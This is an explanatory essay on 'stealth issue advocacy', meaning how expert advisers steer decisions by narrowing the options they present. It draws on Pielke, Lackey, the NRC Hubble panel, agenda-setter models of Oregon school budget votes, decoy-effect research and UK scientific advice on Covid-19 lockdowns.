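# Stealth Issue Advocacy: How Experts Steer Decisions by Narrowing the Options They Present

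## What stealth issue advocacy means

Stealth issue advocacy is the promotion of a preferred policy by someone who claims to be only reporting facts or giving neutral advice. The term comes from writing about scientists who advise governments, but civil servants, generals and software can do it too. Advisers usually do it through the option list, the courses of action they present to the decision-maker. An adviser who controls the list can largely determine the decision even though someone else formally makes it.

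Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado, explains the idea with a hypothetical example in *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, the opening chapter of his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). A visitor who doesn't know the restaurants in town asks you, a local who does, where to eat.

Suppose a visitor asks you where to eat dinner. Pielke distinguishes four roles you could take. A pure scientist takes no interest in the decision and hands over the government's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. A science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers the visitor's factual questions but does not discuss what to do. An issue advocate steers the visitor to their own favourite place. An honest broker of policy alternatives describes every restaurant in town and lets the visitor choose. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, goes through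 all four in her review of Pielke's book for *American Scientist* (2008).

These are ideal types, and Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist, except for some graduate students in their first months of funding. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, an online introduction to the scheme, he defines issue advocates by their wish to reduce the available choices, often to a single one, and calls their work fundamental to a healthy democracy. The honest broker aims to clarify the choices or add to them, as a travel website does when it lists flights without telling anyone where to go. Pielke thinks committees do this better than individuals, because one person rarely knows everything relevant or sees an issue from enough sides.

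In the book's closing chapter, Pielke describes a fifth character, the stealth issue advocate, who claims to be a pure scientist or science arbiter while using scientific authority as a tool of advocacy. Suppose the local in the story wants to eat at a friend's Thai restaurant. When the visitor asks what is good nearby, the local praises the Thai place, mentions a pizza counter that closes in ten minutes and doesn't bring up the Ethiopian restaurant next door. Everything the local says is true, and the visitor freely chooses the Thai restaurant.

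### Where the phrase comes from

The word "stealth" entered this discussion from fisheries science. Robert Lackey, a senior fisheries biologist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, based his short paper *Normative Science* (2004) on a talk to his colleagues. In it, he complained that much of what they offered policy makers as science had policy preferences built into it. He defined "normative science" as information developed, presented or interpreted on the basis of an "assumed, usually unstated, preference for a particular policy", and called using it stealth policy advocacy.

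His main example is the argument over dams and salmon in the Pacific Northwest. Scientists can estimate, with some confidence, what would happen to the fish if an agency breached a particular dam. That estimate alone doesn't show that the agency should breach it, because the dam may also supply electricity, irrigation and flood protection, and somebody has to weigh those against the fish.

Lackey also objects to words like "degradation", "improvement" and especially "ecosystem health", because they convey a preference along with the finding. People generally assume that health is good, but either a malarial swamp or the rice paddy that replaces it can be called healthy, depending on what the speaker values. He wants scientists to write "change", "increase" and "decrease" instead.

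In a later essay for an Oregon State University magazine, Lackey explained that he says "stealth" because the average listener is unlikely to notice the advocacy. A reader replied that a huge clearcut above a salmon stream really would degrade the stream for salmon, and that a scientist who says so is just stating a fact. That seems right, but Lackey's complaint still applies when a scientist calls the stream "degraded" without saying "for salmon", because the word then conveys a preference without stating the standard behind it.

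In a January 2006 blog post, *Normative Science*, Pielke (2006) quoted Lackey at length and connected his argument to the honest broker. That spring, in the magazine *Regulation*, Pielke (2006) credited Lackey with the phrase "stealth issue advocacy". Lackey's 2004 paper uses "policy" where Pielke uses "issue", though a former student remembers both versions from Lackey's classes.

The meaning changed slightly along with the wording. Lackey was mostly concerned with bias in factual statements, while Pielke is concerned with the range of choice. A scientist could follow all of Lackey's rules about vocabulary and still leave out half the options.

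### The linear model

Honest scientists can end up doing this, and Pielke blames what he and others call the linear model of science and policy. In this model, experts first settle the facts, and the right policy then follows from them.

If the facts dictate the policy, whoever wins the argument about facts also wins the political argument. A scientist with a political preference therefore has good reason to argue for it as a dispute about data, where scientists have more authority than anyone else. Opponents have the same incentive. "Sound science" and "junk science" become labels for research that helps or hurts a cause, and neither side has to defend a policy because neither has proposed one.

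This is why Pielke distrusts the standard advice that scientists should stick to the facts. Decision makers still need to know what a finding means for their choices. If experts won't discuss those choices openly, he argues, political considerations still enter, hidden in a debate that is supposedly about science.

Pielke does think the linear model works in some cases. If fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming, they all want to live, so they can use information about where and when it will strike to decide whether to go down to the basement. If the same fifty people were deciding whether to permit abortion in their community, no measurement would bring them to agreement. Pielke criticizes experts who treat disputes like the one over abortion as though better information would settle them.

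His longest example is the dispute over *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmental problems were less severe than environmental groups claimed. Environmental groups campaigned to discredit the book, and some scientists threatened to boycott its publisher, Cambridge University Press. Lisa Sorensen of the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the groups involved, defended the campaign by predicting that opponents of clean energy would misuse the book. That is a respectable political reason, but most of the scientists who attacked Lomborg argued about his science. John Holdren, a prominent environmental scientist, said that exposing the book's errors was "not a political act but a scientific duty". Lomborg also appealed to science, writing that sound political decisions had no basis other than the best available scientific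 evidence.

Lomborg and his critics did discuss policy on two topics, which Pielke uses to test whether policy follows from facts. On forests, they disagreed about the science but agreed about what to do. On climate change, they largely agreed about the science but disagreed about whether the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, was worth having. Neither combination should occur if facts determined policy.

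Two cases are enough to refute the claim that settling the facts always settles the policy, but they don't show how often it does. Jasanoff thinks Pielke overreaches. She points out that almost everyone would rather have information before acting than after, so to that extent everyone subscribes to the linear model. She also reads Holdren more kindly, as perhaps defending the careful work of balanced expert committees against one man's idiosyncratic view. She worries instead that values shape how scientists collect and codify information, which is closer to Lackey's complaint than to Pielke's.

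### Four ways to narrow a choice

"Narrowing" covers several different manoeuvres, and an adviser can use one without the others.

The least noticeable way to narrow the options is to word the question so that it leaves some out. If a local asks a visitor "Which Thai place would you like?", the question rules out the Ethiopian restaurant without anyone having to argue against it. Often someone else wrote the question and the adviser accepted it.

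Omission means leaving off an option that the decision maker could take and might prefer. It is hard to notice because the decision maker sees only the options that remain. An omission usually results from a screening rule, a test for which options stay on the list, such as "places within five minutes' walk." Unless the local states the rule, the visitor won't know to say that ten minutes would be fine.

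An adviser can also narrow a choice by adding options to the list. A decoy option, such as the pizza counter about to close, is one the adviser lists to make another look better, without expecting anyone to choose it. Decoys can shift what people choose, and they also make the adviser look generous, so the number of options on a list is a poor guide to its fairness.

Finally, an adviser can steer a visitor by choosing how to rank the options. Even if the list includes every restaurant and describes each one fairly, the adviser can order it by distance when the visitor cares about price. The choice of criterion is easy to mistake for a technical detail.

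### The Hubble panel

One of Pielke's accusations, about the Hubble Space Telescope, is specific enough to check. In January 2004 NASA cancelled a space shuttle flight to repair the telescope, citing the risk to the crew after the loss of *Columbia* the year before. Scientists and the public protested. NASA began work on a robotic repair mission instead, and Congress directed the agency to request a study from the National Research Council, the US national academies' body for advising the government. The Council's panel recommended flying the shuttle.

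The day after the panel released its report, Pielke (2004) wrote in *Two Points on the NRC Hubble Study* that the Council had chosen to advocate the one option that best fitted the panel's "clear bias". He said that almost all the members had very close ties to NASA or to Hubble, and that they should have set out and evaluated the full range of options. In his 2006 article, he asked whether the committee had considered other options and on what basis it had rejected them.

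The National Research Council's *Assessment of Options for Extending the Life of the Hubble Space Telescope* (2005) answers both questions. The panel spent most of its effort comparing two options, a shuttle repair and a robotic one, and rejected the robot mainly because of timing and reliability. Gyroscope failures would probably end Hubble's science in 2007, and the robot would not be ready before early 2010, leaving a gap of 29 months. No one had ever carried out the docking manoeuvre autonomously, or by remote control with a time delay. The panel estimated the risk of getting less than three more years of science from the telescope at about 30 percent for the shuttle flight and 80 percent for the robot.

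The National Research Council panel also went through each mission stage by stage, listing what could go wrong, how likely it was and how bad it would be. NASA had allowed 39 months to develop the robot, while the Aerospace Corporation estimated in an independent study that it would likely take 65. The panel admitted that NASA had not finished a quantitative risk assessment for either mission and that the panel's own tables were qualitative judgments. It compared the risk to the crew on the Hubble flight with the risk on one more trip to the International Space Station and found very little difference. The panel's argument relies heavily on that comparison, which is persuasive only to someone who already accepts the risk of the station flights. Panel member Roger Tetrault was open about this premise in Ron Cowen's report for *Science News*.

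So the panel did weigh another option at length and gave reasons. NASA was seriously developing the robotic mission and had a contractor for the arm, so the mission wasn't a decoy.

The National Research Council panel covered a third option in much less detail, giving it three paragraphs. Two new instruments for Hubble already existed, and several teams were studying whether to "rehost" them by flying them on a new spacecraft. The panel wrote that "there was not time" to explore the idea thoroughly, that most versions were still undefined, that early cost figures suggested no large saving, and that a new spacecraft might fail. This is the closest the report comes to an omission, but the panel disclosed that its review was limited.

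The option the panel really did leave out was to let Hubble fail and spend the money on other science. Under its statement of task, which the National Research Council printed as an appendix, the panel was to assess "options for extending the life" of the telescope. It was free to conclude that extending Hubble's life wasn't worth the risk, and it could consider cost when comparing approaches, but nobody expected it to make budgetary recommendations. For scientific priorities it relied on the astronomers' most recent ten-year plan, which had assumed the repair flight would happen. The panel wrote that it was "neither asked nor constituted" to revisit those priorities, which is fair. But it added that it did not endorse re-examining them. That is a strange thing to volunteer about a subject outside its remit, and on this point Pielke's suspicion looks reasonable.

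In February 2005, two months after the panel reported, Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, asked the wider question of whether Hubble was worth saving if the money came out of other NASA science (AIP, *Witnesses Question Priority of a Hubble Servicing Mission*, 2005). His committee estimated that a shuttle repair, a robotic repair or a new spacecraft would each cost between $1 billion and $2 billion. Joseph Taylor, a Nobel laureate who had sat on the Hubble panel and co-chaired the ten-year plan, replied that neither repairing Hubble nor rehosting its instruments should take priority over new science missions, though he thought the repair would be well worth the cost at $300–400 million. Louis Lanzerotti, the panel's chair, said he would "have serious questions" if the $1 billion came from other science programmes.

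Neither man was contradicting the report. In December they had ranked the shuttle flight first among ways to save Hubble. In February they were answering a different question, about how to spend a billion dollars on science, and the flight was no longer their first choice. In this case, the options were limited mostly by the wording of the question, which was part of the assignment.

The remaining charge is self-interest. In the same article, Pielke describes a US Food and Drug Administration panel that voted on whether certain painkillers should be on the market. Ten of its 32 members had consulted for the manufacturers. Those ten voted 9 to 1 to keep the drug Bextra on sale, while the others voted 12 to 8 to withdraw it. That is evidence that interests influenced votes. For Hubble, Pielke offers only the members' backgrounds. The National Research Council lists 21 members, including astronomers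 and retired NASA staff, but also the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose professional interest, if he had one, presumably favoured the robotic option. Pielke may be right that the panel leaned towards saving the telescope, but he hasn't shown that this leaning decided the ranking.

### Two conditions, and the question of intent

Advice has to meet two conditions to count as stealth issue advocacy. The adviser claims to be neutral, and the adviser's list is narrowed in favour of one policy. An open campaigner meets only the second. Since any list is shorter than the set of things a person could conceivably do, "narrowed" has to mean something stricter than "incomplete": the list leaves out, or handicaps, an option that the decision maker could take and might prefer. (Whether anyone can produce a truly neutral list is a separate dispute.)

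By this standard, the Hubble panel is a weak example of stealth issue advocacy. It was supposed to provide an independent assessment, and its list of options was narrow. But it published its instructions, stated which questions it had not addressed and argued openly for its conclusion, so a careful reader could see the limits of the list. In 2006 Pielke called the report "political", but he did not explicitly call it stealth issue advocacy.

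Writers disagree about whether stealth issue advocacy has to be intentional. Pielke usually writes as if it does. *Stealth Issue Advocacy* (Pielke, 2010) defines the practice as claiming to focus on science while really seeking to advance a political agenda. His example is Jane Lubchenco, then head of the US agency responsible for weather and ocean research, who told reporters that her agency's role on climate change was to inform people, not to convince them. Pielke didn't believe her. But in the remarks he quotes, she recommends no policy and sets out no options, so the example meets at most one of the two conditions above, and even that depends on his inference about her intentions.

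Lackey writes that advocacy through loaded words is "sometimes unintentional", but he still counts it as stealth advocacy. Jasanoff reads Pielke's criticism as covering experts who have not admitted their advocacy even to themselves. Pielke also allows for unintentional cases when he warns that scientists who call themselves "science communicators" without thinking about their role are likely to engage in stealth advocacy.

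Lackey's version is more useful for examining actual advice. A decision maker who never hears of an option can't choose it, whether the adviser hid it or forgot it. Outsiders can usually compare what an adviser claimed with the options the adviser listed, but they can seldom establish a motive. Intent still matters a good deal in deciding how much to blame the adviser.

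## How control of the alternatives changes the result: Oregon's school budget votes

Whoever controls the alternatives in a vote can get a result that most voters would not have chosen, without hiding anything from them. The best-known evidence comes from school budgets in Oregon. In the 1970s, a school board there needed local voters' approval every year to spend more than an amount fixed by law. Voters could accept or reject the board's budget, but they couldn't put a smaller one on the ballot. If they kept rejecting it, the district could spend only the fixed amount, which in many districts was too little to run the schools.

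The boards were openly asking for money, so this was not stealth issue advocacy. But the case shows how controlling the alternatives can by itself change the result.

### How a bad fallback helps the board

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much a board can change the result by controlling the alternatives. They assume that the board wants the largest budget it can get. A board can want this without being greedy, since a school superintendent may sincerely believe that more spending is good for the town.

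Take a voter whose ideal budget is m, and who likes a budget less the further it lies from m in either direction. Call the fallback outcome q, and suppose it is below m. If she votes no, she ends up m − q below her ideal. If she votes yes to a budget x above m, she ends up x − m above it. She votes yes as long as the overshoot is no bigger than the shortfall:

x − m ≤ m − q, which means x ≤ 2m − q.

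With m = 100 and q = 70, the board can get 130. The voter would much rather have 100, but that option isn't on the ballot.

In an electorate with preferences like these, the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ranked by ideal budget, decides the result. If she accepts 130 over 70, so does everyone who wants a larger budget than she does, and together they make a majority. Two candidates competing for her vote would both have to promise something close to 100, so the extra 30 comes from the board's monopoly on proposals.

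Under the formula, a worse fallback also gives the board more power, because each dollar cut from the fallback adds a dollar to the largest budget the board can get. With a fallback of 40 the board can get 160, and with a fallback of zero it can get 200. If the fallback is 100, the board gains nothing from its monopoly.

The exact figures assume that voters mind overspending and underspending equally. Romer and Rosenthal assume only that each voter has one ideal budget and likes budgets less as they move away from it on either side. Under this weaker assumption, the direction of the result is the same, but the decisive voter may no longer be the median one. They illustrate the result with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one, whereas in ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size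 for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a project that they would all prefer to be smaller.

Oddly, voters can therefore be better off if the board may levy some tax without asking them, because that raises the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal also had doubts about "zero-base budgeting", a reform then before Congress that was meant to cut waste by making federal agencies justify their budgets from zero every few years. If an agency does something that nobody wants to lose, and the agency writes the proposal, a fallback of zero gives it more bargaining power.

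### What happened in Oregon

Oregon's unusual rule for the fallback made a good test because it depended on spending in 1916, which the school boards of the 1970s couldn't change. The legal amount was roughly a base related to that spending, increased by 6 percent a year. By 1971 that growth had multiplied the base by about 25. A district that had spent generously in 1916 had a comfortable fallback, while many others had a fallback of zero. If voters simply got the budget that the median voter wanted, spending in 1916 shouldn't have mattered once researchers allowed for differences between districts in the 1970s.

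In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) compared school boards' proposed budgets per student in 111 districts that held budget votes for the 1971–72 school year, adjusting for family income, the tax cost to a typical household and the number of students per family. They estimated that a fallback below $211 per student would be too low to keep schools open. The average proposal was $957. Boards with a fallback just under $211 asked for 14.3 percent more than boards with a fallback just over it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 25 percent, so the evidence for an effect is decent but its size is uncertain.

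The threat of closure was real. In rare cases, voters rejected a district's budget and its schools shut for several months.

Above the threshold, a 10 percent higher fallback went with proposals estimated to be about 2 percent higher, although the simple formula predicts that proposals fall as the fallback rises. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) had extended the model to boards that can't predict who will turn out to vote, and in that version the relationship can go either way. So the Oregon data support the claim that boards gained from the prospect of closed schools, but not the rule that a dollar off the fallback adds a dollar to the budget.

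Ladha and colleagues also found that voters behaved as though they didn't know about state aid, which averaged $229 per student. They inferred this from spending patterns rather than by asking voters. They estimated that the overlooked aid raised proposed spending by about 30 percent, because boards added it to what local taxpayers were willing to approve. Overlooking the aid also made the fallback look worse than it was. If voters had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. If that's right, much of the boards' power came from a mistaken belief about what would happen after a no vote, and an adviser could exploit the same mistake by describing the fallback too gloomily.

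Boards could try again after losing a vote. The 1979 model implied that a board should start high and lower its budget with each attempt, but this prediction failed too. Of the 42 districts that lost their first vote, 16 resubmitted the same budget, three raised it, and only ten cut it by more than 2 percent. All 42 eventually passed a budget. One possible explanation is that a first defeat frightens people into voting. In a Michigan district that Daniel Rubinfeld studied in the 1970s, an identical budget passed on the second attempt after more women with school-age children turned out.

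Comparisons between districts always leave some doubt, since towns that spent heavily in 1916 may differ from others in ways researchers can't measure. A change in Oregon law allows a different kind of test. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited the boards' ability to use the fallback as a threat, as the model predicts.

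But not every board wants the biggest budget it can get. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found that large Oregon districts used low fallbacks from 1981 to 1986 to get more than the median voter wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, found a similar split among 544 New York districts. Large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

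Boards and voters can also disagree about what to buy. Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025), in *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, applied the same kind of model to 7,511 votes on school building bonds in eight states. They estimate that voters prefer more classroom space while districts prefer upgrades such as athletic facilities. A district that writes the ballot measure can put both in one package, so that voters can't approve one without the other.

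### An adviser who controls only the list

An adviser can sometimes steer a decision by controlling the list of options, even without the power to force a yes-or-no vote. The decision maker can usually ask questions, send the adviser's paper back or do something that isn't in it.

Suppose a decision maker wants to spend about 100 on a programme, and an adviser who wants more gives her three options: 70, 128 and 200. These are 30, 28 and 100 away from her ideal, so she picks 128. The arithmetic is the same as in Oregon, with 70 as the fallback. As long as 70 is the best alternative she can see, the adviser can get her to spend up to just under 130.

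The adviser has one advantage over an Oregon board, whose fallback was fixed by law, because the adviser can choose the low option. Replacing the low option of 70 with 50 lets the adviser get up to 149. But the adviser is limited by what happens if the decision-maker rejects the whole list. If the programme already costs 90 and would continue at that level, rejecting the list leaves her only 10 from her ideal, so she would reject 128.

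Adding 100 to the list ends the effect, because she picks it whatever else is there. Removing 200 changes nothing, because she still prefers 128 to 70. For someone who consistently picks the option nearest her ideal, all the steering comes from omitting 100. Yet 200 is the option people tend to notice and complain about, as critics did with the troop options President Obama received in 2009. It affects her choice between the listed options only if people tend to choose the middle option.

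### Do people drift to the middle?

Psychologists have tested two versions of this idea, and the evidence for one is much better than for the other.

The better-supported version involves an option that is plainly worse than one of the others. Suppose flat A scores 8 for location and 4 for size, while flat B scores 4 and 8. Now add flat C, which scores 7 and 3. Nobody should want C, since A beats it on both counts, whereas B beats it only on size. Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that adding an option like C makes more people choose A. This broke a basic rule of rational choice theory, that adding an option should never make anyone more likely to pick an existing one. The rule had survived every earlier test, according to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*.

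The 200 is bigger than 128, and someone who wanted a large programme could reasonably prefer it, so it isn't a decoy of this kind. If it helps 128, it does so by making 128 the middle option, a "compromise effect" that Itamar Simonson described in 1989. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) analyses a rule in which people choose by how options rank on each attribute, and proves that the rule can produce the effect of a plainly worse decoy but never the compromise effect. Under that rule, each step up in rank adds the same amount to an option's score, so an option that comes second on both attributes can't outscore both of its rivals.

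*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies since 2014 that failed to find the decoy effect. In 2014, Frederick, Lee and Baskin found no effect when they showed people pictures of fruit, with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy. Yang and Lynn got similar results that year with images and verbal descriptions, and in 2021 Trendl, Stewart and Mullett found no effect when people chose between films by title. These researchers suspected that the effect was largely confined to artificial choices between rows of numbers.

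Hasan and colleagues then ran their own large test, with a design that the journal had accepted before they collected the data. They had 2,293 people choose between consumer goods such as laptops and walking shoes, and varied the order of the options, the layout, and whether people saw figures or graphs. They found a robust decoy effect across these conditions, though its strength depended on the order and on whether people saw figures or graphs. For the walking shoes, 61.7 percent of the choices between the two non-decoy options went to the one the decoy favoured, compared with the 50 percent expected if the decoy had no effect. In the earlier experiments they re-examined, this share ranged from 50.4 to 82 percent.

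*How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* examines wine sales in Britain and finds the same bias in real purchases, but far less of it among people who buy wine often. Nobody assigned shoppers to different shelves, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, ministers and generals regularly choose from option papers, so experience might reduce the bias in them too.

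A recent test found weaker evidence for the compromise effect. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies comparing people with AI models built to imitate them, and one of the studies included a middle-option experiment. The human participants as a whole did not show the effect, but the more attentive ones did. That is a reason not to dismiss the effect, but the result is weak support for the idea that a high option reliably pushes people to the middle.

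So an adviser who wanted to help 128 by adding an option would do better to add an inferior version of it, such as 128 spent on the same programme with a later start, than to add 200. Even then, in the experiments only some people changed their choices between shoes or flats, usually for very small payments, but leaving out 100 works on every decision maker who picks the nearest option and doesn't know that 100 is possible.

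### When leaving an option out fails

The adviser needs that ignorance, because a decision maker who knows about the 100 can just ask for it. The Oregon boards didn't need it, since voters knew that a smaller budget was possible but had no way to get it on the ballot.

She may also suspect that the list leaves something out without knowing what. If it has only 70 and 128, she may well ask about the space between them. Adding 200 might make her less likely to ask, because the steps are then 58 and 72 and the list looks like a fairly regular scale.

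Suppose she does suspect that something is missing and can ask someone else. If asking costs her the equivalent of 10 and will certainly turn up the missing option, she asks whenever the best option on the list is more than 10 from her ideal. An adviser who wants to avoid that can offer 110 but not 128. If the second adviser has only an even chance of finding the missing option, the limit rises to 120. A cheap and competent second opinion therefore restrains the first adviser even if she never actually seeks it. (This assumes that the first adviser knows she might.)

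If models of voting are a guide, asking the same adviser for another list is less dependable. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), a proposer who can keep making new proposals, each adapted to the current default, gains dictatorial power under fairly general conditions. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) finds that when voters know something the proposer doesn't, being able to revise a proposal sometimes helps the proposer and sometimes hurts.

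The adviser usually also knows more than the decision maker about how good each option is, but the discussion so far has treated the options' merits as obvious once listed. Yeon-Koo Che, Wouter Dessein and Navin Kartik study this problem in *Pandering to Persuade* (2013). In their model, the adviser and the decision maker agree about which projects are better. They differ only over the outside option of doing none of them, which has some value for the decision maker and none for the adviser.

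In an invented example, project A is worth either 10 or 1, with equal chances, and only the adviser knows which. Everyone knows project B is worth 4. Doing nothing is worth 5 to the decision maker. If the adviser honestly recommends B when A is worth 1, the decision maker refuses, because 4 is less than 5, and the adviser gets nothing. So the adviser always recommends A. The decision maker knows this but accepts, because A is worth 5.5 on average, which is still more than 5. Half the time they end up with a project worth 1 when both would have preferred B.

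Whether the adviser distorts the advice depends on how much doing nothing is worth to the decision maker. If it is worth only 3, she will accept B, so the adviser can safely tell the truth. If it is worth 6, she no longer trusts a recommendation of A and does nothing. The distortion appears at values in between, where the adviser can still win approval, but only for a project that looks good enough.

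The adviser narrows the list here for a different reason than in the 70, 128, 200 example. The adviser shares the decision maker's preferences between the projects but doesn't recommend B, expecting her to reject it. Civil servants who drop an option as "unrealistic" may be doing much the same thing. This example also shows that knowing about the missing option isn't always enough. The decision maker knows that B exists, what it is worth and what motivates the adviser, but she has no independent way to find out whether A is any good.

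## Scientific advice to British ministers during Covid-19

In early March 2020, British ministers knew that China had confined millions of people to their homes to stop Covid-19, but they had no detailed estimate of what a lockdown would do in Britain. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who could have helped produce one, later said he hadn't spent enough time on it because he wasn't sure politicians would accept anything so radical. Mark Woolhouse, who belonged to the same modelling committee, by contrast thinks advisers came to offer ministers little except lockdown.

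Both men gave evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which the government set up in 2022 under the retired judge Heather Hallett.

### How SAGE worked

Most scientific advice reached ministers through SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. SAGE has no permanent members. The government's chief scientific adviser chairs it and invites experts to suit the emergency. In a health emergency, the chief medical officer for England co-chairs it. Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty held these posts in 2020. SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, according to Hallett (2025) in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, her report on how the UK's four governments made decisions.

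SAGE was supposed to advise on science and leave policy to ministers. On paper that makes it a science arbiter.

Civil servants supplied the questions, known as commissions. At first most came from the secretariat of COBR, the government's emergency committee, and from May 2020 they came from a Covid-19 taskforce in the Cabinet Office. Vallance told the Inquiry that the government often asked for more detail than the evidence could support, and James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural science group, found some early commissions vague.

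The modellers, who met in a sub-group called SPI-M-O, often brought analyses that nobody had requested. Edmunds (2023), in *First Witness Statement of Professor John Edmunds*, says that his colleagues at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine did the vast majority of their Covid work on their own initiative, often "in anticipation of likely future policies". So the modellers' guesses about policy helped to determine which policies they studied. Leon Danon, another SPI-M-O participant, told the Inquiry that modellers from the London School and Imperial College London dominated the group. If he is right, guesses by modellers at those two institutions had a large influence on which policies the group studied.

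After each meeting, SAGE's secretariat wrote minutes setting out an agreed view, and the two chairs approved them. The practice goes back to when Deirdre Hine reviewed the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic and recommended giving ministers "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

SPI-M-O reached agreement by examining its teams' estimates rather than averaging them. If one team's estimate of R, the average number of people each infected person infects, differed from the rest, the other teams would challenge it, and might find that the team had used different data or assumptions. If the figure still looked sound, the group took it into account when deciding how confident to be in the result. The Government Office for Science, which supports SAGE, described this process in its closing submission to the Inquiry.

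Advisers can include a dissenting estimate by widening the range they give, but a dissenting argument is harder to include. Hallett found that SAGE's minutes excluded minority opinions and that SAGE only occasionally stated its level of confidence. Whitty agreed that SAGE should have stated its confidence more thoroughly from the beginning.

Vallance and Whitty then took the advice to ministers. The other scientists had no direct contact with senior politicians, and Edmunds describes the two chairs as "scrupulous" about not repeating what ministers had discussed in private. He thinks the separation was right, because elected politicians have to weigh the science against economic and social effects and need privacy to do so. But it left the scientists unsure what happened to their advice, which Rubin said "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

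### How lockdown got onto the list

In January, modellers began studying ways to slow the virus. According to the Government Office for Science, on 25 February SAGE discussed a package of measures that, judging by experience abroad, had a realistic chance of reducing R to about 1. The accompanying advice was that the measures would slow the epidemic but not halt it.

A table from Imperial College London's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020), dated 2 March, gives an idea of which options modellers had numbers for. It combines five measures: stopping mass gatherings, closing schools and universities, isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households, and social distancing for people over 65. For each combination, it gives the estimated reduction in cases, deaths and peak demand for critical care beds. None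 of the combinations includes distancing for the whole population, so a minister could use the table to find the best of them but not to see what a stronger one would achieve.

Edmunds writes that the modellers were "slow to model the implication of lockdown policies in detail". They found it difficult to tell how far the government was prepared to go, and he wasn't sure that measures as radical as lockdowns were politically acceptable. As a result, in early March they spent less time on lockdowns than they should have.

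Modellers put off studying lockdown because politicians seemed unlikely to accept it. Their guess about the politics was reasonable. The note of the prime minister's morning meeting on 2 March describes the aim as protecting vulnerable people while keeping "as liberal an approach for others as we can". But the delay left ministers with little evidence for deciding whether to accept a lockdown, and they might have thought differently with better estimates.

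The adviser in Che, Dessein and Kartik's model does something similar by not recommending a project that the decision maker would refuse. But that adviser knows what the decision maker would refuse, whereas Edmunds was guessing. (The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk describes a related "paradox of scientific advice", in which advisers have to make political judgments to be useful and compromise their neutrality by making them.)

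The Government Office for Science gives a different account of this period. It says SAGE had identified a wide range of measures that together came close to what people later called lockdown, and that ministers had to choose among them. It points to a government briefing of 8 March, which lists "social distancing for all" alongside home isolation, school closures and shielding for the elderly.

The two accounts are compatible. Lockdown, or most of its parts, was on the list by 8 March, but the modellers hadn't studied it in as much detail as other measures. An option without good estimates is at a disadvantage when the others come with figures for deaths and hospital beds. Listing an option without good estimates is still less serious than omitting it, because a minister who sees it can ask for the numbers.

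Modellers can't study every option, so they have to prioritise. If they also listed the options nobody had modelled yet and explained why, ministers could correct any wrong guesses about which options they would accept.

It is unclear how much this guess delayed the lockdown. The Government Office for Science mainly blames poor data. Scientists realised that the epidemic was further along than they had thought only in the week before 16 March, when they had hospital and GP figures and a better understanding of how far the data lagged behind events. The Office says most witnesses who discussed the timing thought that measures should have come days rather than weeks earlier.

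### What Report 9 compared

On 16 March, Imperial's modellers published what became the best-known British scientific paper of the early pandemic. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9, compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic and protect those most at risk while immunity built up in the population. Suppression would push R below 1 and keep cases low until a vaccine arrived, which might take 18 months or more.

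They simulated people living in households and mixing at school, at work and in the wider community. They assumed that each case would infect 2.4 others if nobody took precautions, and that 0.9 percent of infected people would die. Then they tested combinations of isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households, distancing for over-70s, distancing for everyone, and closing schools and universities.

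| Strategy for Great Britain | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation: isolation, household quarantine, distancing for over-70s | about 250,000 | at least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone | 87,000 | 11,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, distancing for everyone, closing schools and universities | 19,000 | 2,000 |
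| Suppression: all four of these measures | 13,000 | 1,800 |

Britain could provide at most about 5,000 critical care beds. The suppression figures cover two years. During that time, the government would impose distancing, along with school closures if the package included them, whenever critical care units diagnosed more than 100 new cases in a week, and would lift the measures when that number fell to 25. Distancing would be in force for 77 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the package.

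The results depended heavily on how long the measures lasted. For mitigation, Ferguson and colleagues assumed three months, or four for the over-70s. If isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone lasted three months, they cut deaths by only 13 to 19 percent, because the epidemic could return afterwards. Restricting the distancing to over-70s cut deaths by about half. But if, over two years, the government repeatedly brought back distancing for everyone, combining it with isolation and household quarantine cut deaths by more than 80 percent.

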